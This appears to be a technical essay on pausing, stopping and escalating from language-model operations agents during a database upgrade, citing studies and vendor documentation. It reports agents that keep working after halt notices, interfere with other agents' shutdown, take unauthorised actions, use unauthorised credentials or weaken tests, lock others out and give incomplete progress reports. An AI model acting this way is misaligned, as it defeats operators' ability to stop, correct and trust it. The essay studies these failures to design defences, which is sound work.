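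Patroni, Red Hat and UiPath describe only manual ways to end a pause. A pause that ends manually can't expire too early, but forgetting to end it does more harm. Operations Manager requires a duration of between five minutes and two years, but expiry times can go wrong too. Microsoft describes an administrator, Dan, who pauses monitoring of all computers at one site from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. A colleague then schedules a pause from 10 a.m. to noon for the 500 of them that run a database. The second end time replaced the first, so those 500 computers left maintenance mode three hours early and Dan received false alerts. An update to the 2019 version fixed this by keeping the latest end time. That version is now out of support, and even with the fix, administrators had to correct schedules by hand when the clocks changed, which in Europe happens early on a Sunday.

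When a pause expires, the agent does not have to regain all its powers at once. It would be safer for the agent to report how the system differs from its desired state and ask before changing anything, though automation that overrides administrators rarely does this.

### Objecting for a limited time

Sometimes the agent has information that the administrator lacks. Suppose she declares the pause at 22:45, and the agent has detected that the standby stopped receiving changes at 20:00. With automatic repair paused, the company would have only one current copy of its bookings. A time-limited objection lets the agent delay the pause by, say, ten minutes and explain why. She can then repair the standby, or start the pause at once if she already knows about the problem. If she does nothing, the pause begins at 22:55.

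Kubernetes has a similar mechanism for upgrading the machines an application runs on. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* assumes that machine administrators and application owners may know little about each other's work. The owner so writes a disruption budget, which limits how many copies of the application can be down at once for planned work. If the ticket website should have five copies and the budget requires at least four, an administrator can remove one copy but not two at once.

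Before upgrading a machine, the administrator drains it by moving its programs to other machines. The draining tool requests the eviction of each copy of a program, and Kubernetes rejects any request that would break the disruption budget. The tool retries until the machine is empty or a time limit runs out. In the manual's example, an application needs two of its three copies, and the replacement for an evicted copy doesn't fit on the remaining machines. The drain stays blocked until the administrator adds a machine. The block was useful in this case because it exposed the capacity shortage before customers noticed it.

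Deleting a copy directly bypasses the budget, so an administrator can always act in an emergency, but any agent with permission to delete can bypass the budget too.

The large cloud companies set different limits on how long a budget can delay an upgrade. The figures come from Google Cloud's page, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) page *Understand each phase of node updates* and Microsoft's *Configure rolling upgrades for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) node pools*.

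| Service | How long the budget can block a drain | What happens then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud, standard upgrade | One hour | The service evicts the remaining copies and continues |
| AWS | 15 minutes | The upgrade fails, and a person can repeat it with a force option |
| Microsoft | 30 minutes by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 24 hours | The upgrade stops, and a later operation resumes it |

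Google's default is the only true time-limited objection, because the administrator's decision takes effect without further action once the time runs out. At AWS and Microsoft, the objection stands until a person steps in. If nobody is watching, Google's rule installs the security fix but may take the application down, while the AWS and Microsoft defaults keep the application running on the old version. A fixed hour can also be too short. In *GKE Upgrade and PDB*, a forum thread, a user worries that Google's limit would expire before his search database had moved its data to another machine, though he doesn't report an actual loss. AppViewX's *Potential Failure Scenarios and their Mitigations* warns that some of the vendor's programs may take up to an hour and a half to finish their jobs. That exceeds all three defaults, and the vendor advises killing the programs.

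Microsoft's *Upgrade options for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* describes a compromise in which customers can quarantine a machine that fails to drain while upgrading the others. Microsoft notes that someone then has to clean up the quarantined machines by hand.

According to AWS's *Maintaining Amazon DocumentDB*, customers who object to a required database update can defer it until a published date, after which AWS installs it in the next maintenance window. In rare cases, AWS can force a critical fix outside the window.

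Budgets can also cause problems by blocking maintenance. A budget that allows no disruption makes every drain fail, and Microsoft tells customers to relax the budget, or to delete it and restore it afterwards. Anyscale, which sells software for running AI workloads, installs a budget that blocks ordinary drains of one of its components, so its customers have to empty their machines another way. Cloud Native Now's *Pod Disruption Budgets* describes budgets that outlive the application they protected and stall drains without anyone being able to find out why. A broken application can also block an upgrade, because by default the drain waits for it to become healthy.

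Most of these faults come from objections that have no owner, no stated reason or no time limit. A language-model agent could also raise a new objection every ten minutes, which would amount to a veto. It should get one objection per instruction, another only if it can point to a new fact, and none against an emergency stop. Disruption budgets are in everyday use, but they are fixed rules people write in advance. Giving a language-model agent a timed right to object is still only a proposal.

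### Stopping an agent from outside

Suppose at 01:45 the administrator lets a language-model agent run the repair scripts on the upgraded database, and five minutes later it starts rebuilding the wrong table. She could ask it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well such requests work. An agent checking a server's health received a notice to halt, issue no more commands and report to its operator.

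Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs and went on to run about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up. These models are well behind today's, and the shutdown experiments suggest that clearer wording would have helped.

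Requests worked better when they reached the agent before it had begun. When a server displayed a notice forbidding automated access, the four models that engaged with the notice withdrew in 55% to 100% of runs. This favours declaring maintenance before an agent starts a task. Munirathinam's notice can include a reason, a scope and an expiry time, much like a maintenance declaration, and he built a version that delivers it to anyone who connects to a PostgreSQL database. On the night of the upgrade, however, an agent trying to connect at midnight would probably not see the notice, because the database accepts no connections then.

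Munirathinam also tried a stop that didn't depend on the model's cooperation. The harness around the model ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt notice appeared. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to cooperate. This is unsurprising, since the harness follows a fixed rule and the test used simulated tools, but it shows that the stop belongs in the harness.

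An outside stop can act at several points, and each leaves something behind.

| Measure | What it prevents | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the agent's process | Further decisions by that process | Commands the database has already received, helper programs, and a restart by another program |
| Revoking its credentials | New logins | Open sessions and temporary credentials that have not expired |
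| Cutting its tools or network access | New actions by that route | Jobs already waiting on other systems |
| Cutting its link to the language model | New plans | Scripts already running |

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check whether it is pending or complete. The article also reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised that emergency controls may need to stop the agent's processes and cut both its network access and the links to the machines that run the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency also wants organisations to keep these parts separate where possible, which would make it easier to shut off one without the others.

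The stop controls built into agent software do not reliably stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the wait. Some actions also took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout. With real models in control, this kind of failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). That rate overstates the everyday risk, because on more natural tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan also found 13 public incident reports that support the findings on cancelled actions and on actions repeated after a pause.

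Khan's remedy is a gate outside the agent's software that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee fails if an agent has any way around the gate, and the same is true of the execution broker that He and Yu designed.

The order of the steps also matters. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Nvidia, describes a system that replaces a running agent task after its instructions change. The system withdraws the old run's authority to affect anything, then limits how long that run can continue, then cleans up. When the engineers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. The same order suits the ticket company. If the administrator ended the agent's process first, a supervising program might start a fresh copy with valid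 credentials. She should close the gate, then cancel queued jobs, then end the process, and finally check the database for commands that are still running.

There is little field evidence that stopping an agent from outside works. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. After staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm. An hour would be far too slow to stop an agent like Reddit's autoscaler.

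### Safe states, checkpoints and rollback

Stopping a system quickly can be a mistake if it has to be shut down in stages. An escalator can halt anywhere, but a chemical plant needs what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. A database upgrade is more like the plant. The last two rows of the table assume that she chose the upgrade tool's "link" mode.

| Moment of the stop | Condition of the bookings | Way back to a safe state |
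| --- | --- | --- |
| 23:50, before the shutdown | The old server is running | None needed |
| 00:30, while the tool copies files | The old data is intact and the new copy incomplete | Discard the copy and start the old server |
| 01:25 in link mode, before the new server first starts | The old version is still recoverable | Rename at most one file and start the old server |
| 01:50 in link mode, after the new server has written data | The old version is unsafe to use | Finish the work or restore the backup |

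At 01:50, the safest course may be to let the agent finish its current step. Suppose the step needs four more minutes, and stopping halfway would force a three-hour restore. An immediate stop makes sense only if the agent could do more harm in those four minutes than the restore would. The administrator can wait if the agent is rebuilding an unneeded table, but if it is deleting bookings, she has to stop it immediately and accept the restore.

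Checkpoints shorten that wait. Suppose the agent has to convert ten million bookings, which takes 50 minutes. If it runs the job as a single database transaction, the job either completes or changes nothing, so stopping it after 49 minutes is harmless but wastes 49 minutes of work. If it works in batches of 10,000, each batch takes three seconds and a stop loses at most three seconds of work. But the stop may leave half the bookings in the old format and half in the new, which is safe only if the ticket website can read both. A checkpoint records where the work stopped, but the designers still have to make sure that the system can run in that half-finished state.

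When a Google Cloud customer cancels a standard upgrade, machines already being upgraded finish and the others keep the old version, so none is left half upgraded. In a "blue-green" upgrade, Google creates a second set of machines, moves the programs to it, and keeps the first set for another hour by default while the customer checks the result. The customer can pause the upgrade or go back until Google starts deleting the old machines. This method temporarily doubles the number of machines, and the deletion can't be paused.

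Proposals for language-model agents differ on how much an agent may do after a stop order. Munirathinam's draft standard lets it take the smallest step that results in a safe state. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests, is stricter. An agent passes its interruption test only if it does nothing except observe, pause, hold or cancel queued work, save a checkpoint, report and ask whether it may resume. An agent that acknowledges the order but keeps working fails.

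The stricter rule is easier to check, but it could leave the ticket company's database half converted. The looser rule relies on the agent to judge what "smallest" means, and agents that put their task first may well allow themselves more work than necessary. The company can avoid both problems by marking the safe stopping points before the upgrade. The agent may then continue only to the next marked point, and the gate can enforce this limit.

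### Resuming work and handing over

When a paused agent resumes, its information about the system is out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies a related problem, in which users change their instructions while an agent works through a series of web pages. It reports tests of six strong models, in which even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the state of the website with the new request. An agent that resumes at 02:30 on the assumption that the old database version should be running would make the same mistake, with worse results than in a web task.

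The administrator should therefore update the desired state before she ends the pause. The agents can then compare it with the live system and list the changes they would make, without making any. If an agent proposes to start the old server, she can fix the error before it does harm. Jobs that came due during maintenance also need care, because running them all at once at 02:30 could overload a database that has only just reopened. UiPath skips these jobs and logs them so people can decide which still matter.

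An upgrade may also run past the end of the administrator's shift. If her shift ends at 06:00 and the work runs until 07:00, a colleague has to take over a pause that is in her name. He needs to know what is paused and why, which step the work has reached, how to roll it back and what remains untested. The right to end the pause should pass to him with her role, since otherwise he may have to wake her or let the pause expire.

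An administrator who stops an agent also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks of the change. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) separate the ability to carry out a change from the authority to accept those risks, and argue that agents have only the ability. At the ticket company, an agent could finish the tests at 06:30, but a person would still have to decide whether to reopen sales with two tables unchecked. Wang and Liu say their theory still needs testing.

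### The stand-down drill

A company can find out whether its stops work by rehearsing them. Homeland Security Newswire defines a stand-down drill as a test of whether an agent told to stand down has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. It insists on testing agents as a team, which has some experimental support. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports a study of 17 models by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

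In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes how to test whether an agent stops on command. An employee gives the agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notification and a queued account update, and someone withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then independently check whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work and what the logs recorded. Tsipursky also recommends that credentials expire with the maintenance window and that the same limits apply to any task the agent delegates.

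For the ticket company, the drill should produce numbers that people can compare from one month to the next.

| Measurement | Where to look | What would count as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from the order to the last change | The database's own log | Any change after the agreed limit |
| Work left running | Process lists, queues and helper programs | Anything the agent started that is still active |
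| Access left open | A login attempt with each old credential | Any that succeeds |
| Condition of the data | The same tests that follow an upgrade | A state from which neither version can run |
| Time until people can carry on by hand | A clock | Longer than the company can afford to close sales |

The table should not include the agent's own report that it has stopped, because many stops in Khan's tests were recorded but did not actually stop the agent. The slowest result is more informative than the average, because one late command can corrupt the data. Staff should also practice on a copy of the database, ordering the stop at different moments, including in the middle of a risky step. Even after thirty drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

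So far, these drills are only proposals in two opinion articles, neither of which reports results from running one. The Homeland Security Newswire article recommends giving agents no access to a system until they pass. That may be too strict for an agent that only reads sales figures, but it is reasonable for one that can restart the database.

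## When and how an agent should call a human operator

Maintenance mode covers the conflicts the administrator foresaw when she declared it, but an agent may still encounter something the declaration doesn't mention. Suppose that at 00:20 the account running the upgrade starts copying the night's backup to a machine that isn't on her list. The copying could be an extra precaution or a theft. The defensive agent isn't allowed to suspend the account and can't tell from its data which explanation is right, so it has to call someone who can.

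An escalation asks the operator to decide a case that the rules don't settle. A notification, such as a report that a disk is 80% full, needs no answer, and the agent carries on. A request for routine approval, such as a request to sign off a new version of the ticket website, does need an answer, but the company expected it and has a standard for judging it. If a company sends all three through one channel, its staff will probably learn to treat escalations as casually as the rest.

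### What should trigger a call

An agent should call an operator before any irreversible action, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. It should also call before undoing a person's recent change, even if its own action would be easy to reverse. At Reddit, this rule would have required the package manager to call an operator before it switched the autoscaler back on. An agent should also call when it is unsure of someone's authority, for instance when it can't confirm the role of the person giving an order.

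The agent should also call a human operator when its action would affect other users, as in the evaluation shutdown at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case that ended better. Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand Kubernetes Pods and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, an automatic check on each action, flagged the commands before they ran. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Repeated blocks are also a sensible trigger for an operations agent to call its operator.

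A designer could instead let the agent weigh the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start from a simple comparison. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, W the cost of a wrong action and A the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average, so the agent should escalate when

p < 1 − A / W.

If a phone call at midnight costs €50 and wrongly restarting a web server costs €500, the agent should call unless it is at least 90% sure that restarting is right. If wrongly starting the old database costs €50,000, it should call unless it is at least 99.9% sure. This calculation assumes that the person answers at once and correctly, so it overstates the value of asking a tired or absent administrator.

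DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at 53% accuracy, as if a mistake were only about twice as bad as asking. The smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%, as if a mistake were about eleven times as bad. A line fitted to the results suggests that two other models would escalate most decisions even if the prediction were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since nobody had told the models how bad a mistake would be. But neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a company that replaces one model with another may get a very different number of escalations.

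The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because it greatly underestimated its accuracy on loans and greatly overestimated it on toxic comments.

Some models did better when told how bad a mistake was relative to escalating. When a mistake counted as four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases without that information and in 87% with it and more time to reason. Further training brought one small model to 100%, but each test question stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. An agent on a live database doesn't have that figure either, so fixed rules are safer triggers, with the agent's own uncertainty as an additional reason to call.

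### Automatic, confirm first and never

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to write such rules. It sorts a cyber-defence agent's actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a human operator's confirmation, and those it must never take. The system sits between the part of the agent that plans a response and the part that carries it out, and it builds on the NATO group's architecture for autonomous defenders.

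Each rule has an IF part and a THEN part. The IF part names a source, a type of action and a scope, such as one folder or one network address. The THEN part gives a constraint and, where necessary, a replacement action. For example, if any source tries to delete anything on the website, REGARD blocks the deletion and returns a "not found" error. An expert who knows the business writes the rules, while a system administrator keeps REGARD running. REGARD denies any planned action that matches no rule, which is safe but requires the expert to think of every useful action in advance.

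When two rules conflict, REGARD applies the stricter one. In an example from Panigrahi and colleagues, one rule forbids deleting anything in the users' folder and another allows deletions in one of its subfolders, so REGARD refuses to delete the subfolder.

Letting bans override permissions works well for maintenance. The ticket company's administrator can temporarily ban starting the database without having to find every standing permission that allows it. Emergency exceptions are harder. A narrow permission can't override a broad ban, so the expert has to write the exception into the ban itself.

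The case studies cover a website and a network. Two website rules stop the agent from deleting content and from reading the administration pages. Two network rules stop it from allowing connections to a name server and from adding firewall rules. All four are denials, so the case studies show that a program can match and enforce such rules, but not how confirmation would work. Panigrahi and colleagues mention that administrators could give their input through a web page, but don't specify what happens if nobody does. They also report no measurements of harm prevented or useful actions blocked. Those measurements would matter for the firewall rule, because defenders often stop attacks by adding firewall rules, and a permanent ban would prevent the agent from doing so.

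For the ticket company, the right category can depend on the night.

| Action | Ordinary night | During the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a server's condition or write to a log | Automatic | Automatic |
| Restart a crashed web server | Automatic | Automatic |
| Start or promote a database server | Automatic | Never |
| Suspend the database administrator's account | Automatic on strong evidence | Confirm first |
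| Delete an old backup | Confirm first | Never |
| Disable the break-glass account | Never | Never |

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, would put the rules inside the agent's reasoning instead. Before each important action, the agent would check rules for the whole company, the workflow, its own role and the current situation, and then proceed, correct its plan or escalate. This could help with cases that no fixed pattern describes. But they acknowledge that a language model may decide the same question differently in different runs. An agent could use this reasoning to decide when to call the operator in additional cases, while a separate program enforces the "never" column.

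### What an escalation channel changes

Rules help only if the agent has a way to ask a human for help and uses it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 102 software repair tasks with added obstacles. Some obstacles needed outside help, such as a read-only folder that only someone with higher privileges could unlock. For each obstacle, the researchers defined the evidence an agent had to see before it could conclude that it was stuck. They ran every task with and without a tool for escalating to a human, and allowed up to 80 steps.

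| Runs in which only outside help could solve the problem | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent saw enough evidence that it was stuck | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average number of further actions after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| The run ended only when it hit a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| The agent made an unsafe request after seeing the evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

By the eighth step, the agents typically had enough evidence to stop, so their difficulty was acting on it. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence. These requests included attempts to use credentials the agent had no right to and changes that weakened the tests. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18% of these runs.

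This is good evidence that giving agents a way to ask for help reduces harmful persistence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the agents that had it were also told to hand over problems they couldn't solve. Both groups could already end a task honestly by declaring their work unverified, so the explicit invitation to ask may have mattered as much as the tool.

The effect also depended heavily on the model. With the tool, the share of runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but the smaller of two Qwen models escalated in only 20% of the runs where it should have. Chen and colleagues then added a monitor that detected signs of an obstacle and reminded this Qwen model to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, escalations rose from 16% to 43%. When a script removed the obstacle after each escalation, successful repairs rose from 8%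 to 22%. The ticket company could use a similar monitor to remind an agent of the upgrade whenever the agent finds the database down.

Making it easy to ask for help also led to some needless calls. In ten runs, agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models that were already good at stopping. An agent should therefore retry, if retrying is harmless, before it calls an operator.

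None of the obstacles involved a person working on the same system. The main experiment tested whether agents would escalate, but the run ended when they did, so it could not test whether they would wait for an answer.

### What the message has to contain

The person who receives an escalation at midnight may have been asleep or busy, so she needs to know what the agent saw, what it proposes, what will happen if nobody answers, and by when. For the unexplained copy of the backup, the message might read as follows.

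| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent saw | Since 00:20, the upgrade account has been copying last night's backup to machine D7, which is not on your maintenance list. The log is attached. |
| What it doesn't know | Whether you or a colleague started this copy. |
| What it proposes | To suspend the upgrade account. If the copy is yours, this may stop the upgrade with both databases down. |
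| What it has done | Nothing on the database servers. Monitoring continues. |
| If nobody answers by 00:31 | The account stays active. I will block the connection to D7 and keep calling. |
| What it needs from you | Who owns D7, and should the copy continue? |

Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for an agent that manages systems in the Azure cloud, gives a much shorter sample request. The agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers buttons to approve or deny. This is adequate for a routine restart, but it doesn't include a deadline or explain what happens if nobody answers. It also omits whether anyone has recently changed the application, which an administrator would most need to know during maintenance.

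Agents often describe their own progress incompletely in escalation messages. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 of these messages without showing it which model had written each one. Nearly all of the messages fully described the obstacle and the help required, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as what it had already changed or tested. The rater judged that 74% contained enough information for the recipient to act at once. The rating model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also wrote some of the messages and received the highest score, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

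During an upgrade, a request to the operator could be dangerous if it leaves out what the agent has already done. For example, if an agent has already restored the old login rules but asks only about the next step, the administrator may approve that step assuming nothing has changed. A request form with a required field for completed actions would help, particularly if the computer filled it in from its own log.

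### Silence, a second person and the wait

If an agent's objection has a time limit, the person's earlier instruction takes effect when the time runs out. An escalation may have no earlier instruction to fall back on, so the company has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody responds.

If nobody answers, the agent should usually default to the outcome that people can most easily undo. An agent that wants to delete an old backup should keep it, since somebody can delete it in the morning. An agent that wants to pause a sales report because the disk will be full by 00:50 can reasonably do so, because the report can resume later. A general rule that silence means consent would be dangerous, because an agent could get approval for almost anything by asking when nobody is likely to answer.

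The deadline for an answer should depend on when the harm would occur. If the disk will be full at 00:50 and pausing the report takes five minutes, the agent can wait until 00:45. It should also leave time to call a second person. Suppose the administrator answers within five minutes on 80% of nights and her colleague on 70%. If their chances of answering are independent, both fail to answer on 6% of nights. If a telephone fault also cuts off both of them on 3% of nights, the figure rises to about 9%. Using separate channels can therefore help as much as adding a third person.

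The second person must be awake and have authority over the matter. If someone may have stolen the administrator's account, the agent has to phone her or ask a security administrator, because a reply from that account doesn't prove that she sent it.

While the agent waits for an answer, it must leave the disputed matter alone, but it can collect evidence and continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it suspends an account and then asks whether it should have, the administrator has to repair the damage before she can decide anything. Some Claude instances in the migration experiment asked for a human only after they had locked the others out. If an agent may act on the disputed matter before it gets an answer, its question is little more than a notification.

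AWS pauses its operations agent at this point. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, each approval includes the identifier of the paused action that requested it, which should prevent it from releasing a different action. If the approval comes late, the agent should also confirm that the facts still hold before it acts. For example, if the agent proposes an action at 00:21 and the administrator approves it at 01:40, the new database may be running by then.

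Waiting for an operator can be too dangerous when the harm is fast and permanent. The company can agree beforehand on a narrow emergency rule for such cases, naming the sign that triggers it, the single action it allows and how a person can end that action. A rule such as "Block a transfer to an unlisted machine if nobody answers within ten minutes" leaves the agent little to interpret and lets the administrator plan for a blocked transfer, while "Protect the database" is far too broad.

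### People who approve without reading

The strongest criticism of escalation is that the operator may approve a request without understanding it. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read larger and rarer requests more closely. However, people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

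Anthropic tested attention to permission requests more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

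The study also suggests that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. People refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. If a person had reviewed everything after auto mode, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These are Anthropic's own results, published in support of its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an administrator would probably be more careful with her own database. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The test commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a command to start a database looks ordinary. It is dangerous at 00:10 only because of an upgrade, which the administrator knows about but an automatic check may miss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production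 systems.

Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue. In this study, though, even testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands. If the same held at the ticket company, cutting the number of requests could raise the refusal rate from about 5% to only 17%. Better-prepared requests can supply missing facts, but they can't give the recipient expertise she lacks. They may even make matters worse if the agent has misunderstood the situation, because a clear, well-organised but mistaken message could increase automation bias, the tendency Perez described to defer to a machine when it is wrong.

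Redesign can help with some of this. The message can include logs that the agent didn't write, and it can ask for a fact instead of consent. "Who owns D7?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Approve?", because somebody who doesn't know has to find out or admit it. The company can also measure staff attention, as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending a harmless test request that they ought to refuse. If staff approve most of these, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard and should move the most dangerous actions to the "never" column.

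### Approval modes in operations products

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for investigating and repairing faults, has two main modes. In Review mode, it proposes changes to Azure infrastructure and waits for someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role to approve them. In Autonomous mode, it makes the changes and reports them afterwards. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* also describes a read-only mode for agents that should only monitor. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

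The defaults are easy to misread. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous and overrides the agent's. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers have to change the default to follow its advice. In an October 2025 product update, Microsoft had promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. At the ticket company, an administrator who saw "Review" on the main settings page might assume that the agent would ask before acting. But if bookings failed at midnight, a response plan with the default setting could restart the database without asking.

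Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automating the ones that staff consistently approve. That is reasonable for faults that occur every week, but the ticket company upgrades its database about once a year. In a month without an upgrade, staff would approve every proposal to restart a stopped database. The company would then automate restarts, which cause trouble during the upgrade.

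AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents on its own but needs a person's approval to make changes. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it starts looking for the cause as soon as it learns of an incident, then proposes a plan. If the customer's staff need more help, they can escalate to AWS's support engineers, who receive the findings automatically. Since June 2026, AWS has also offered a set of permissions for what *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* calls "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes a person has approved.

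Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* reports a test from August 2026. The customer first had to give the agent a role for making changes, which it lacks by default. The agent needed an operator's approval for every change and received only the rights for the approved operations. It could not make one change to network access because the operation was unsupported.

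| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts without asking | Investigates, and makes changes in Autonomous mode | Investigates and proposes a plan |
| Asks first | Before changing Azure infrastructure in Review mode | Before every change |
| Main risk during the upgrade | A response plan left on its Autonomous default | An operator who approves a restart by habit |

Customers can remove some of the points where AWS's agent stops for a person by connecting it to other tools. AWS describes a pipeline in which the agent sends its findings to a coding agent, which writes the repair and submits it for review. A person only has to approve the repair before the pipeline deploys it, so the approver is the last person who could notice that the agent had mistaken an upgrade for a fault.

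### One escalation, with and without a reply

Suppose the copy to machine D7 is genuine. The administrator decided to keep a second copy of the 400-gigabyte backup on a spare machine but forgot to add that machine to the maintenance list. At 0.1 gigabytes a second, the copy takes about 67 minutes. The company has agreed on the emergency rule for transfers to unlisted machines.

| Time | With a reply | Without a reply |
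| --- | --- | --- |
| 00:20 | The agent notices the copy and changes nothing | The same |
| 00:21 | It phones the administrator on her registered number and sends the message | The same, but she is in a machine room without reception |
| 00:24 | She answers that D7 is hers and allows the copy until 01:30 | The agent collects more logs |
| 00:26 | The agent has recorded her answer and added D7 to the list | It phones the security administrator on call, who doesn't answer |
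| 00:31 | The copy and the upgrade continue | It blocks the connection to D7, leaves the account active and keeps calling |
| 00:45 | The copy and the upgrade continue | She returns, reads the message and lifts the block |
| 01:30 | The copy is complete and the new database starts | The new database starts, and the copy needs another 11 minutes |

The administrator lost 14 minutes of copying because of the missed calls, assuming that the copy can resume where it stopped. The upgrade finishes on time because it never needed the connection to D7. If the agent had suspended her account at 00:20, the upgrade tool, which has to log in several times, could have failed and left both databases down.

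The wait would have done more harm if the copy had been a theft. By 00:31 an intruder would have taken 66 gigabytes, about a sixth of the bookings, and the company could not have recovered them. The company might therefore let the agent block such transfers at once and ask afterwards, since wrongly blocking a copy delays it by only a few minutes. It should still leave the decision to suspend the account to a person, because wrongly suspending it during an upgrade is much harder to repair.
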